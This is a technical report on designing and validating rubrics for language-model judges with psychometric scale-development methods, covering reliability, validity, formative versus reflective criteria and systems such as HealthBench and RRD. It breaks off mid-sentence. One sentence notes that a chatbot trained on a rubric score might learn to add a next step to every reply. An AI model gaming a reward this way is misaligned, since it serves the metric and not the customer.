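# Building and validating rubrics for language-model judges with scale development methods

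## What a judge rubric is and what scale development does

A judge rubric is a written set of criteria that a language model applies when it scores text. Developers use these rubrics where no program can check the answer, such as for essays, research reports or customer service replies. They use the scores for benchmarks, data filtering and training new models. Scale development is an older method for building questionnaires and tests. Psychologists and educational testers write more questions than they need, try them on a sample of people, discard the ones that fail, and check whether the rest measure what they should. Both methods use a list of questions to put a number on a quality that nobody can observe directly.

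In this report, the *judge* is a language model that scores a text, the *response*, under a fixed prompt and fixed settings. The response is usually the output of another model. The *rubric* is the full set of criteria, with any weights and the rule for combining scores. A *criterion* is one question or statement in the rubric that receives its own score. Psychometricians, who study measurement in psychology and education, call it an item. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces the rubric to the scoring guides of educational measurement. Experts write some judge rubrics by hand, and language models generate many others.

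### A judge prompt and its output

Suppose a shop accepts returned electronics for 30 days. A customer who bought headphones five weeks ago asks whether she can still return them. A chatbot replies that she can, because the shop allows 60 days, and asks her to bring the receipt. Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026), in *PReMISE*, use an invented 60-day window of this kind as their example of a fluent reply that a poor rubric lets through. A developer might score the reply with this prompt:

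```
Read the shop's returns policy, the customer's question and the response.
For each criterion, decide whether the response meets it. Treat each
criterion separately. Return JSON with a verdict (MET, UNMET or
CANNOT_ASSESS) and one short piece of evidence.

1. The return period in the response matches the policy.    weight 5
2. The response answers the customer's question directly.   weight 3
3. The response tells the customer what to do next.         weight 2

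[policy, question and response go here]
```

The judge might return:

```
[{"criterion": 1, "verdict": "UNMET", "evidence": "60 days; policy allows 30"},
 {"criterion": 2, "verdict": "MET",   "evidence": "says she can return them"},
 {"criterion": 3, "verdict": "MET",   "evidence": "asks her to bring the receipt"}]
```

A scoring rule then turns the verdicts into one number. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), an open-source framework for judges of this type, divides the total weight of the met criteria by the total positive weight, which here gives (3 + 2) / 10 = 0.5. Negative weights act as penalties. If the rubric also contained "the response promises a refund that the policy rules out", with weight −4, and the response met that criterion, the score would drop to 0.1.

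### Choices in the design of a rubric

With the prompt above, the judge gives a verdict on each criterion, whereas a holistic rubric has it give one overall score. Chen and colleagues describe two finer-grained types: analytic rubrics, which score several dimensions separately, and atomic rubrics, which reduce each criterion to a single yes-or-no proposition. The usual reason for separating criteria is to limit *halo*, the spread of a rater's overall impression into scores that should be independent. Rao and Callison-Burch go further than the prompt above by sending each criterion to the judge in its own call.

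Splitting a judgment into smaller checks can make a judge less accurate. *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (2026) compared ways of judging whether a reference text supports an answer. On two question sets where a good answer has to be complete, every judge was more accurate with a holistic rubric than when it split the answer into claims and checked each one. This makes sense because checking the claims in an answer does not show what the answer left out. On one of the two sets, splitting the reference and checking whether the answer covered each part beat the holistic rubric by 12.5 to 21.3 percentage points.

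Criteria also differ in their possible answers. With a binary criterion, the judge decides whether the response does something. With a graded one, it rates how well the response does it, on ordered levels. Rao and Callison-Burch tested Google's Gemini 3 Flash as a judge on CHARM-100, a set of 100 synthetic chatbot conversations with reference labels. On factual accuracy, the only binary criterion, the judge matched the label 87% of the time. On the four graded criteria, it matched exactly 38 to 58% of the time and came within one level 85 to 93% of the time. Because only one criterion was binary, the gap in exact matches may come from what the criteria measure as much as from their format.

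Whoever writes a graded criterion has to choose how many levels it has. *Best Practices for Developing and Validating Scales* (Boateng, Neilands and colleagues, 2018) reports from survey research with people that five to seven levels give more reliable answers than two or three, and that reliability stops improving at about seven. There is less evidence for judges. *PersistBench* (2026), a benchmark of how models use long-term memories, compared scales of 5 to 10 points on 30 samples with three judge models. The 5-point scale did best, with exact agreement on 40% of samples. The numbers assigned to the levels can also affect scores. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) reversed the numbering of the levels, kept their descriptions the same, and converted the scores back afterwards. The change affected every judge at least somewhat.

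The last choice is how many prompts the rubric should cover. A *reusable rubric* applies unchanged to many prompts. CHARM-100, for example, uses the same six criteria for all 100 of its conversations. A *prompt-specific rubric* applies to only one prompt. ResearcherBench, a benchmark for AI research agents, has 931 criteria for 65 questions, or about 14 per question. Only prompt-specific criteria can name the exact facts that an answer needs. Roy and colleagues also point out that flaws in a reusable rubric spread through every benchmark, filter or training run that relies on it.

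A rubric's scope also affects how much scale development can help, because the statistics require applying the same criterion to many responses. When Rao and Callison-Burch scored three research agents on ResearcherBench, each criterion applied to only three responses, far too few to tell a good criterion from a bad one. A criterion in a reusable rubric can apply to hundreds of responses.

### One model, two instruments

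Roy and colleagues write the score of response *x* to prompt *p* as J(*p*, *x*; *r*), where J is the model and *r* the rubric. Changing *r* changes the function, so one model with two rubrics amounts to "two different evaluators". The headphones reply above scored 0.5. Under a rubric whose only criteria are helpfulness, factuality and clarity, the same model may well give it a high mark, since the reply is friendly and direct and no criterion covers the policy.

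*Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) split the strictness of checklist-based judges into four sources: the rubric's content, its layout in the prompt, the rule for combining verdicts, and the judge model. The rubric's content had the largest effect.

*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026) reports a similar result for examination answers. Six judge configurations from two model families graded answers to 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national examinations. The choice of judge explained 0.2% of the variance in scores, and the answer itself explained 95.6%. However, a further test on twelve of the questions found that reliability depended almost entirely on the official answer in the rubric, rather than the written criteria. When Lin removed the criteria and levels but kept the official answer, reliability stayed at about 0.88, on a scale where 1 means that the judges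 are interchangeable. When Lin removed the official answer too, reliability fell to 0.63 and scores rose by 7.4% of full marks.

Tone, helpfulness and tact have no answer key, so the criteria alone have to define the standard. The choice of judge model also seems to matter more without an answer key. On CHARM-100, where all judges used the same rubric, Gemini 3 Flash matched 60% of the reference labels, GPT-5.4-nano matched 51%, and the small, older Llama 3.1 8B matched 19%. The measuring instrument is therefore the judge and the rubric together, and evidence that a rubric works with one judge may not hold for another.

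### Construct, reliability and validity

A *construct* is the quality that a scale or rubric should measure, such as extraversion in a person or helpfulness in a response. Zickar (2020) warns in *Measurement Development and Evaluation* that a scale's questions, not its name, define what it measures. Some scales labelled "extraversion" included dominance while others concentrated on sociability, and their scores correlated only modestly. Two rubrics called "helpfulness" can likewise measure different qualities and produce different scores.

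*Reliability* is how far scores would repeat if something irrelevant changed, such as the judge, the run or the wording. The classical model behind it treats each observed score X as a true score T plus a random error E:

X = T + E

The true score is the average that endless repetitions would give. The error averages zero and has no correlation with T, so the variances add up, and reliability is the share of the observed variance that comes from true scores:

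reliability = Var(T) / (Var(T) + Var(E))

If true scores across a set of responses have variance 0.04 and errors have variance 0.01, reliability is 0.04 / 0.05 = 0.8. Averaging four scores of each response, with independent errors, cuts the error variance to 0.0025 and raises reliability to 0.94. Scales include several questions about one construct for much the same reason, since errors specific to each question partly cancel.

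Reliability is the ratio of true variance to total variance, so it can be low even when judges mark consistently. Six of Lin's questions had no published criteria and at most a reference answer. The judges disagreed about answers to these questions no more than about answers to the twelve questions with the most detailed rubrics, and they repeated their own marks more closely than on any other questions. Reliability was still only 0.47, compared with 0.94 or more on the other questions, because every answer received much the same mark, which left little true variance to detect.

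A "true score" can include consistent bias. If a judge adds a little for length every time, that bonus is part of T. Repeated grading therefore can't establish *validity*, the degree to which scores measure the intended construct. Lin partially checked validity with two answer sheets whose proper scores were known in advance. The judges gave the empty sheet zero in all 432 gradings and gave the official answers 99% of full marks on average. Judges could pass that check and still put the answers in between in the wrong order, and Lin had no human marks to compare with the judges' scores.

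### The three phases of scale development

Boateng and colleagues divide the work into three phases and nine steps. The first phase produces the questions.

1. Developers define the construct and its boundaries, then write at least twice as many questions as they want to keep, drawing on theory, existing scales and interviews.
2. Experts, usually five to seven, and ideally some future respondents rate whether each question belongs to the construct and whether the set covers it, which is the question of *content validity*.

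The second phase turns the pool of questions into a scale.

3. Between 5 and 15 people answer the draft questions and explain their thinking aloud, so that developers can repair wording that people misread.
4. A varied sample, by common rules of thumb 200 to 300 people or ten per question, answers the whole pool.
5. Developers drop the questions that fail to separate high scorers from low ones or that bear little relation to the rest.
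6. Factor analysis estimates how many unobserved dimensions, or *factors*, lie behind the correlations among the questions that remain.

The third phase tests the result.

7. Developers check on a new sample whether the same factors reappear.
8. They measure reliability, both across the questions in the scale and across repeated occasions.
9. They test validity by comparing the scores with later outcomes, with other measures of the same construct and with measures of different ones.

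The numbered steps don't follow a strict order. Zickar describes the process as iterative, and Revelle and Garner's list of steps for building a scale, in *Measurement*, ends with an instruction to redefine the question and start again.

### From questionnaires to judge rubrics

Most of the parts have a counterpart.

| Questionnaire | Judge rubric |
|---|---|
| Person | Response |
| Item | Criterion |
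| Person's answer to an item | Judge's verdict on a criterion |
| Scale | Rubric |
| Sample of people | Set of responses, of varied quality |
| Second sitting | Second run of the judge |
| No counterpart in a self-report | Judge, in the role of a rater |

In both cases, the data form a grid with one row per person or response, one column per question, and a score in each cell. The methods in steps 5 to 8 use this grid. Filling it with a judge is far cheaper than with human respondents. In one of Rao and Callison-Burch's runs, 819 yes-or-no verdicts on chemistry answers cost 51 cents. At that rate, applying 20 criteria to 300 responses would cost about four dollars.

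Step 3 applies less well to language-model judges. A judge can explain each verdict, but Rao and Callison-Burch caution that such explanations are rationalisations after the fact, so they are weaker evidence of how the judge interpreted a criterion.

The main difference between a judge rubric and a self-report questionnaire is that the judge scores the response on every criterion, whereas people filling in a questionnaire describe themselves. Correlations among criteria can therefore come from the judge as well as from the responses. Personality research shows that this effect can be large with human raters. Revelle and Garner report data in which about 900 people described themselves on several traits and acquaintances described them too. The two sources agreed well on any given trait, with an average correlation of 0.72. But the average correlation between different traits was only 0.18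 in the self-reports, compared with 0.41 in the acquaintances' reports. The acquaintances distinguished less between traits than the people themselves did, and a judge that scores accuracy, clarity and tone may do the same with those criteria.

A single judge also fills every row of the grid, so its odd reading of a criterion can affect every row, and adding more responses does not average the error out. In a survey of 300 people, one person's odd reading of a question affects only that person's row. A second judge may expose the problem, but models can make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) describes five cases in which all five judges gave a response the top level for coherence when the reference label was one level lower. It is safer to compare the judge's scores with human ratings or to test the judge on responses of known quality.

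## How judge rubrics are made today

Most judge rubrics come from experts, from a model that infers them from human preferences, or from a model that writes them from the task itself. In some recent systems, a model also splits broad criteria into narrower ones and filters the results. Systems apply anywhere from no checks to several statistical checks before a judge uses a criterion.

### Criteria written by experts

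HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, contains 5,000 conversations about health. Physicians wrote criteria for each conversation and gave each criterion points, positive for things a response should do and negative for things it should avoid. Dhole (2026), in *RubricRAG*, reproduces the rubric for one message, from someone in labour at a small rural health post with no surgery unit who asks what to do about complications. Nine of the 14 criteria are positive and add up to 75 points. The other five subtract 10 points each. The rubric includes:

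- 10 points for telling the user that staff will arrange an urgent transfer if complications arise
- 10 points for advising the user to work with staff to arrange emergency transport
- 9 points for naming serious warning signs, such as heavy bleeding
- −10 points for failing to advise the user to call for help and prepare for transfer
- −10 points for recommending unproven treatments, such as herbal steam for a fever

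The scoring rule is the same as in the headphones example, and the positive weights total 75. A response that meets the first three criteria but also recommends herbal steam scores (10 + 10 + 9 − 10) / 75 ≈ 0.25.

Three of the criteria listed above concern transfer. A response that doesn't mention transfer misses 20 points and loses another 10, which lowers the final score by 0.4. The physicians may well have intended this, since a transfer could save a life in this case. But a requirement also gains weight when an author accidentally writes it twice, and it is hard to tell from the rubric whether the extra weight was intended.

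HealthBench also has a few dozen consensus criteria that apply to many conversations, and OpenAI compared its model grader's verdicts with physicians' verdicts. Neither safeguard requires a criterion to separate better responses from worse ones.

Dhole tested several judges to see whether specific criteria helped them prefer a physician's response to a deliberately bad one. They did best with criteria written for the conversation being judged. Broader criteria often produced ties because both responses met them. However, the test favoured specific criteria. The bad responses came from a model trying to satisfy rubrics for unrelated conversations, so they were likely to miss what the conversation being judged needed.

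### Criteria extracted from preferences

A preference pair consists of a prompt, two responses and a label for the response that a person, or sometimes a model, preferred. Developers already collect such pairs to train models, and several methods try to recover the criteria behind the labels. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, do this in five steps:

1. A model reads each pair and its label, and proposes principles that would explain the choice, such as selecting the more polite response.
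2. A clustering algorithm groups principles with similar meanings.
3. The method picks one principle at random from each group.
4. A model applies each remaining principle to every pair. The principle counts as a vote for one of the responses, or as irrelevant to the pair.
5. The method drops principles that don't help to recover the labels or that apply to fewer than 10% of pairs. It ranks the rest by correct minus incorrect votes and keeps the top few.

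Suppose there are 65 pairs, as in one of their experiments. A principle with 28 correct and 12 incorrect votes has a net score of 16. Another that applies to only eight pairs and is right on all of them scores 8. A third is right on all five pairs to which it applies, but the method drops it because it applies to fewer than 10% of the pairs. The ranking favours broad principles over narrow, accurate ones. Still, the method tests every principle on the same cases and removes the weak ones, much as test developers do in item analysis.

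Findeis and colleagues then checked the principles on 65 new pairs. GPT-4o agreed with the original labels about as often with the principles as without them. When the researchers reversed every label, its agreement rose from 27% without the principles to 66% with them. The method finds whatever preferences the labels encode, even if the labels favor worse responses. This makes it useful for exposing annotators' biases, but a developer who wants to measure helpfulness needs other evidence that the labels reflect it.

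*From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics* (Xie, Huang et al., 2025) presents Auto-Rubric, which tests each criterion on the pair of responses it came from. A model writes a criterion, and a judge uses it to choose between the two responses. If the judge picks the wrong one, the model rewrites the criterion and tries again, up to ten times. On one set of human-labelled pairs, the share of correct choices rose from 86% to 96% over the rewrites. The test is weak, because an arbitrary criterion has an even chance of passing on any one attempt.

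Auto-Rubric then chooses a varied subset. It converts each criterion into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and adds criteria one at a time to maximise

C = ½ log det(I + EᵀE / (ε²m))

Here the columns of E are the embeddings of the m chosen criteria, and ε is 0.5. If the embeddings have length 1, a single criterion gives C = 0.80. Adding a second criterion with the same meaning leaves C at 0.80, while adding an unrelated one raises it to 1.10. The process stopped after 70 pairs with about 60 criteria, which the method then grouped under five headings. With this rubric, Qwen3-32B's accuracy on RewardBench 2, a test of preference judgments, rose from 75.6% to 82.3%. Randomly chosen criteria gave 79.1%.

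The formula measures redundancy in meaning, whereas scale developers look for redundancy in scores. Two criteria with different meanings can still produce the same verdict on almost every response. Xie and colleagues did calculate some statistics from verdicts on new pairs of responses. The heading on clarity and structure, for example, distinguished between the responses in 98% of pairs and favoured the preferred one in 65% of those. Removing this heading lowered accuracy by 7.1 percentage points. Test developers use similar figures to select questions, but Xie and colleagues calculated theirs after the rubric was finished.

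Wang and Xiong (2025), in *AutoRule*, do less testing. They have a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, explain why one response in each pair is better, and then extract rules from its reasoning. The same model merges duplicate rules, which typically leaves 1 to 2% of the original number. They use all the merged rules and score a response by the share it meets. This score is part of the reward when they train a model.

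Wang and Xiong checked afterwards how often the rules agreed with the preference labels and how stable the verdicts were. In one test of stability, they ran a small judge 100 times on each of 20 responses, with settings that let its output vary. On average, 83.6% of runs gave the majority verdict on a rule. They call this a high degree of consistency, which seems generous because the lowest possible figure is 50%, and two runs on a rule at 83.6% would agree only about 73% of the time.

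CritiQ, a 2025 method by Guo and colleagues, also extracts reusable criteria from human preferences, but for judging the quality of data.

### Criteria written by a model from the task

AgentEval, a 2024 method by Arabzadeh and colleagues, uses a model to write criteria from a description of the task and needs no preference data. According to Roy and colleagues, the method then tests the criteria by deleting random sentences from responses, and removes criteria that fail to distinguish the altered responses from the originals. This test should work well for completeness and coherence, which suffer when sentences are missing, but less well for factual accuracy, since a deletion may remove an error.

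Other systems write new criteria for every prompt. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) aims for rubrics that draw on expert knowledge, cover several dimensions and common errors, give more weight to more important criteria, and contain criteria a judge can apply without outside information.

A model can follow instructions of this kind and still produce an unusable rubric. Dhole asked Qwen3-14B to write HealthBench-style rubrics without giving it examples. Of the ten criteria it wrote for the message about labour, five assign negative points to good behaviour, such as −5 for a response that avoids suggesting home management without professional care. The positive points add up to 17 and the negative points to −17, so a response that does everything right scores zero. This error may be common, because across 300 conversations physicians' responses averaged −0.04 under rubrics written this way, compared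 with 0.37 under the physicians' own rubrics. Testing each rubric on one response known to be good would expose the problem.

RubricRAG, Dhole's own method, gives the model better examples by finding the 20 most similar HealthBench conversations and putting their physician-written rubrics in the prompt. It does not test the generated criteria before they are used. The average score rose to 0.41, and the rank correlation between scores from generated and physician-written rubrics rose from 0.43 to 0.55. The generated rubrics missed 41% of the physicians' criteria, down from 56%, but contained more near-duplicates. In the labour example, the new rubric awards 10 points for stressing transfer and deducts 10 for failing to stress it, much as the physicians' rubric does.

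A judge can be less accurate with poor criteria than with none. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, tested GPT-4o on 350 pairs of responses from JudgeBench, a benchmark of difficult questions on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. The model chose the better response 55.6% of the time without a rubric, but only 42.9% of the time with criteria it had written from the prompt alone. When it was given eight sample responses before writing the criteria, its accuracy rose to 66.8%.

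### Criteria split and filtered in a loop

Shen and colleagues build on this result with a method called recursive rubric decomposition (RRD). It starts with eight sample responses, four from GPT-4o and four from Gemini 2.5 Pro. A model writes roughly seven criteria, and a judge applies them to the samples. If more than two samples meet a criterion, the model writes two narrower ones.

New criteria then go through two filters. The first removes a criterion if it favours responses from a weak model, Llama 3 8B, over those from GPT-4o. The researchers recommend turning this filter off where people may prefer caution, brevity or a refusal, because the stronger model's response may not be the better one. In the second, a model removes criteria that contradict an existing one or share at least 70% of its meaning. The loop ends after 15 rejections, with about 20 criteria on average.

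RRD's rule for splitting criteria conflicts with ordinary item analysis. A criterion that four of the eight samples meet separates 4 × 4 = 16 of the 28 pairs, the most a yes-or-no criterion can separate. One that two samples meet separates only 12. RRD would keep the criterion that separates 12 pairs and try to split the one that separates 16. This may help when all the responses are strong and differ only slightly, but it also tends to add detail to the rubric that nobody asked for.

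In one published example, a user wants a sales email that is as short as possible and focuses on money. The first draft of the rubric had seven criteria, including a limit of 100 words and a ban on technical jargon. The final version has 30, including criteria for a metaphor or story, case studies, the steps of the service and technical details such as caching. The word limit and the ban on jargon are gone, and only a vague criterion about concision remains. An email that did what the user asked would fail most of this rubric. The filters check for overlap, contradiction and the wrong direction, but not for criteria irrelevant to the user's request. An expert reviewer would probably have rejected several of these criteria.

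RRD also adjusts the weights so that correlated criteria don't count the same quality several times. Shen and colleagues show that, under their assumptions, the probability of choosing the wrong response is at most

exp(−(wᵀμ)² / (2wᵀΣw))

where w holds the weights, μ measures how strongly each criterion points to the better response, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the criteria's errors. In the simplest case, m equally good criteria have errors with the same variance and the same correlation ρ. They are then worth m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent criteria. If ρ is 0.2, seven criteria are worth 3.2 independent ones and twenty are worth 4.2. No number of criteria can be worth more than five.

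Finding the best weights would require knowing μ, which takes labelled data. RRD instead sets the weights in proportion to Σ^(−1/2)**1**, where **1** is a column of ones, and estimates Σ from unlabelled scores. Suppose three criteria have equal variance, two of them correlate at 0.8, and the third is uncorrelated with both. The correlated criteria get weights of 0.75 each and the third gets 1, so the pair has 60% of the total weight, compared with 67% under equal weighting. Even if the two were nearly identical, they would each get a weight of about 0.71, so this method reduces double counting but doesn't remove it.

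With these weights, RRD raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 55.6% to 73.3% on JudgeBench and from 67.1% to 73.7% on a much larger set of human preferences. The weights contributed little to these gains, because accuracy was only about one point lower on both tests when a model chose them instead. Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Structure to Validity*, kept the criteria and verdicts fixed and found no consistent gain from RRD's weighting. Accuracy fell by one point with one judge and rose by 0.3 points with another.

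The choice of sample responses had a much larger effect. On JudgeBench, RRD scored 72.4% with samples from Gemini alone and 62.3% with samples from GPT-4o alone. Many JudgeBench questions have a correct answer, so criteria based on Gemini's responses may contain parts of that answer. If so, some of RRD's gain comes from a partial answer key, which also made the judges reliable in Lin's study of examination grading.

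Qian and colleagues published a method in October 2026, ARTS-Hybrid, that comes closest to item analysis for prompt-specific rubrics. It starts from overall quality and splits it into a tree of narrower criteria. At each split, a model proposes several sets of child criteria. The method first removes sets that fail checks on meaning, such as clarity, relevance and coverage of the parent criterion. Two judges then apply the remaining sets to six responses, two each of strong, medium and weak quality. The method chooses the set with the highest value of

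J = 0.25D + 0.30A + 0.45S − λR

D is discrimination, the variance of the set's combined scores across the six responses. A is agreement between the judges on individual scores. S is stability, which is high when both judges spread their scores by similar amounts. R is redundancy, the highest rank correlation between any two criteria in the set, and λ is 0.05 or 0.10.

Stability has the largest coefficient but can change J the least. All scores lie between 0 and 1, which keeps S above 0.98 under the usual definition of variance, so stability changes J by less than 0.01. Discrimination and agreement can each change J by about 0.06, and redundancy by up to 0.05 or 0.10. Redundancy is also hard to estimate from six responses. The rank correlation between two unrelated criteria has a standard error of about 0.45, so some of the redundancy penalty is noise.

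The checks on meaning were necessary. In an experiment with 750 preference pairs, Qian and colleagues chose revised criteria by their scores alone. These criteria discriminated best and produced the least disagreement between judges, but 17.84% failed the checks on meaning. A criterion can reliably separate responses and still be irrelevant to the task. Using both kinds of check raised average accuracy only from 48.1% to 49.9%, about the level of guessing, so the experiment is weak evidence that the method improves accuracy.

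Tests of the full system gave clearer results. On the chat part of RM-Bench, another preference benchmark, accuracy was 64.3%. Removing the step that scores sample responses lowered it to 58.1%, and removing the checks on meaning lowered it to 50.4%. But on a benchmark that tests whether responses stay focused, removing the scoring step raised accuracy slightly, from 85.6% to 86.1%.

### Current systems compared with scale development

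For every system in the table except HealthBench, the evidence that it works comes from preferences or expert rubrics. Inverse Constitutional AI, Auto-Rubric and AutoRule produce reusable rubrics, so a test on new pairs evaluates the same criteria that a developer will use. RubricRAG, RRD and ARTS-Hybrid write new criteria for each prompt, so a good benchmark result supports the method, but the evidence for each new criterion comes from at most a handful of responses.

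None of these systems uses factor analysis to find how many qualities its criteria measure. Several group criteria by meaning instead, but that cannot show whether a judge's scores fall into the same groups. Roy and colleagues audited six sources of reusable rubrics, including their own system, PReMISE, and found that no source did best on every measure.

In the table, "replaced" means that the system does something else for a similar purpose.

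| Step | HealthBench | Inverse Constitutional AI | Auto-Rubric | AutoRule | RubricRAG | RRD | ARTS-Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Define the construct and write criteria | Yes: physicians | Replaced: model explains preferences | Replaced: model explains preferences | Replaced: model explains preferences | Partly: model imitates physicians' rubrics | Replaced: model reads prompt and eight responses | Replaced: model splits overall quality |
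| Have experts review the criteria | Yes: consensus criteria | No | No | No | No | Replaced: model checks overlap and conflict | Replaced: model checks clarity, relevance and coverage |
| Try criteria on responses and drop weak ones | No | Yes: votes compared with labels | Partly: each tested on its own pair | No: only merges duplicates | No | Partly: eight responses and a comparison with a weak model | Partly: six responses and two judges |
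| Find the factors behind the scores | Replaced: five axes | Replaced: groups by meaning | Replaced: five headings by meaning | No | No | Partly: correlations set the weights | Replaced: tree based on meaning |
| Measure reliability | Partly: grader compared with physicians | No | Partly: five repeats of the whole method | Partly: 100 runs on a few responses | No | No | Partly: two judges during selection |
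| Test validity | Partly: relies on physicians' expertise | Partly: new preference pairs | Partly: preference benchmarks | Partly: preferences and results of training | Partly: comparison with physicians' rubrics | Partly: preference benchmarks and results of training | Partly: preference benchmarks and results of training |

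## Deciding what the rubric measures and whether its criteria should correlate

Most of the systems in the table above derive criteria directly from preferences or a task, without writing down what the rubric should measure. Scale developers write that definition first because it determines how to interpret the later statistics. For example, when two criteria barely correlate, one may be faulty, or they may cover separate parts of the quality and both belong in the rubric.

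### Writing the definition

A definition gives the meaning of a construct and its limits. Researchers often use a variable's name as if it were a definition, as Kruasom (2026) points out in *Reflective, formative, hybrid, and composite measurement models in social science research*. Boateng and colleagues advise developers to state the purpose, check that no existing instrument would serve it, and then describe the construct and any dimensions it has. For the shop's chatbot, the result might be:

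- Construct: how far a reply moves the customer towards the correct outcome under the shop's returns policy.
- Included: a correct account of the policy, an answer to the question she asked, and a next step if she needs one.
- Excluded: friendliness, style and length, unless they make the reply hard to follow, and whether the policy itself is fair.
- Intended use: comparing versions of the chatbot on the same 300 customer questions.

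The inclusions and exclusions guard against two faults that Boateng and colleagues describe. A scale can leave out important parts of the construct, or its scores can depend on things that have little to do with the construct. RRD's rubric for the short sales email had both faults because it lost the word limit and gained a criterion for metaphors.

The intended use affects how much a wrong verdict matters. When a developer compares chatbots over 300 questions, random errors in single verdicts mostly average out, though a consistent bias towards one chatbot's style does not. When the shop decides whether to send one particular reply, errors can't average out, and the total score can hide a serious mistake. With the weights of 5, 3 and 2 from the first example, the friendly reply with the wrong return period scored 0.5, and a reply that only quotes the correct period would score the same.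 The first reply is worse because it misleads the customer, while the second is only unhelpful, so a pass mark should come with a separate requirement that the reply states the policy correctly. If the score is a training reward, the chatbot may learn to add a next step to every reply, which is why the definition says "if she needs one".

### Two models of how criteria relate to quality

In a reflective model, the quality causes the scores:

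xᵢ = λᵢq + eᵢ

Here xᵢ is a response's score on criterion i, q is its quality, eᵢ is error, and the loading λᵢ is how strongly q affects xᵢ. Suppose q is clarity, and the criteria are whether a new reader could restate the main point and whether she could follow the text without rereading it. An unclear response will tend to fail both. If q and the scores each have variance 1, and the errors are independent of q and of each other, the correlation between two criteria is the product of their loadings. For example, loadings of 0.8 and 0.7 give a correlation of 0.56.

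In a formative model, the criteria make up the quality:

q = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + r

The weights w are how much each criterion contributes, and the remainder r is whatever the criteria leave out. The HealthBench rubric for the woman in labour fits this model better. Arranging a transfer, naming the warning signs and avoiding unproven treatments each make the advice better, and a response can do any one of them without the others. Under this equation, the criteria can be positively correlated, negatively correlated or uncorrelated.

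One way to tell the models apart is to ask whether the quality causes the criterion to be met or the other way around. If someone explained the main point to the reader beforehand, she could restate it, but the response would be no clearer, so that criterion is an effect of clarity. Adding a missing warning sign to the medical response improves the advice, so that criterion is part of the quality. The test is harder to apply to a text than to a person, because a response has no mood or ability that produces its features. For example, "uses short sentences" could be read as a sign of clarity or as part of it.

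Another test is whether the criteria are interchangeable. Without the criterion about rereading, the rubric would still measure clarity, only less precisely. But if the medical rubric lost its criteria about transfer, it would no longer cover whether the woman reaches a surgeon in time. Kruasom warns against judging interchangeability from high correlations, which can also come from shared wording or a shared measurement method.

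The third test is whether a developer should expect the items to correlate. Muñoz (2025), in *A formative measurement validation methodology for survey questionnaires*, suggests asking whether the answers have to follow the same trend. If someone could reasonably agree with one item and disagree with another, the items are probably formative. This has to be decided from what the items mean, not from the observed correlations. *The Fallacy of Formative Measurement* (Edwards, 2011) explains that low correlations may come from badly designed reflective items, and that formative items may happen to correlate. A judge's halo effect can also make unrelated criteria correlate. Developers should therefore choose between a reflective and a formative model before they look at the scores.

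The choice affects which analyses they run. *Dutch Translation, Cultural Adaption, and Validation of the German Pelvic Floor Questionnaire* (2025) found that the questionnaire's developers had never said which model they assumed. It applied these three tests and a fourth, whether the items share the same causes and consequences. It classified the questionnaire as formative and left out the factor analysis and internal consistency checks that earlier validations had included.

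### Why formative criteria need not agree

The Apgar score is a classic example of a formative set. Virginia Apgar, an anaesthesiologist, developed it between 1949 and 1952 to assess newborn babies. A clinician gives 0, 1 or 2 points for each of five signs (skin colour, pulse, response to stimulation, muscle activity and breathing) and adds up the points.

Colour looked like the weakest sign in the Apgar score. According to *The Apgar score and race* (Jackson, 2025), it caused the most discussion among observers, and few babies earned the full two points for it at one minute. Jackson suggests that Apgar kept it partly because colour changes later than breathing and heart rate. A baby with poor colour but strong breathing and a fast pulse was recovering, while poor scores on all three meant the baby had been struggling for some time. A developer who kept only the signs that agreed with each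 other would have lost this information.

The Apgar score is not purely formative, since a lack of oxygen can affect all five signs. The Finnegan score, a checklist for newborns in drug withdrawal, raises the same difficulty. Westgate and Gomez-Pomar (2017), in *Judging the Neonatal Abstinence Syndrome Assessment Tools to Guide Future Tool Development*, accept that withdrawal causes the symptoms, which suggests a reflective model. They still prefer a formative one, because clinicians use the total to decide when to give medication, and some symptoms matter more than others for that decision. They also cite the low correlations among the symptoms, but this argument is weaker than the one from intended use, because poor reflective items would also have low correlations.

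A 1991 paper by Bollen and Lennox popularized the argument that formative items don't need internal consistency. The argument follows from the two equations. In the reflective model, a common cause produces the correlations, so weak correlations suggest that some criteria measure it poorly. The formative model has no common cause, so its criteria may or may not correlate. *Being Inconsistent About Consistency* (2003) applies the distinction to Cronbach's alpha, a common statistic for internal consistency, and separates questionnaires for which internal consistency matters from those for which it doesn't. In *The COSMIN checklist for evaluating the methodological quality of studies* (2010), an expert panel agreed that internal consistency is interpretable only for reflective items that measure a single construct.

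*Enhancing adverse drug reaction reporting through a pharmacy-led multi-component intervention* (2026) used two sets of survey questions that it had classed as formative in advance. Eight questions about barriers to reporting had an average correlation near zero and a negative alpha. Four questions about knowledge had an alpha of 0.63 before the intervention and 0.81 afterwards. Because both sets were formative, neither result counted for or against the questions.

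Selecting a medical checklist's criteria by their correlations could remove criteria that matter for safety. Nearly every response may avoid recommending herbal steam, so that criterion will hardly correlate with the others, but the rare response that fails it could harm someone. Kruasom lists more suitable evidence for formative sets, including coverage of the construct, the relevance of each item, relations with outside measures, and the effect of leaving an item out. High correlations within a formative set may mean that the rubric counts the same thing twice.

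A rubric can also combine the two models. The quality of medical advice might consist of safety, completeness and clarity, with clarity measured by three reflective criteria. Internal consistency is then a useful check of those three criteria but not of the whole rubric.

### Whether a formative total measures anything

Edwards rejects formative measurement altogether. If the items are parts of the construct, he argues, it makes little sense to say that they cause it. The total is also ambiguous, like the answer to a survey question that asks about three things at once. The two chatbot replies that both scored 0.5 illustrate this problem. Avila, Stinson and colleagues (2015), in *A critical review of scoring options for clinical measurement tools*, found no consensus on how to combine formative items. They warn that when items are averaged, low scores on several can hide a high score on an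 important one.

Knowing the weights does not fully remove the ambiguity, because the spread of each criterion's scores matters too. For two criteria, the variance of the quality is:

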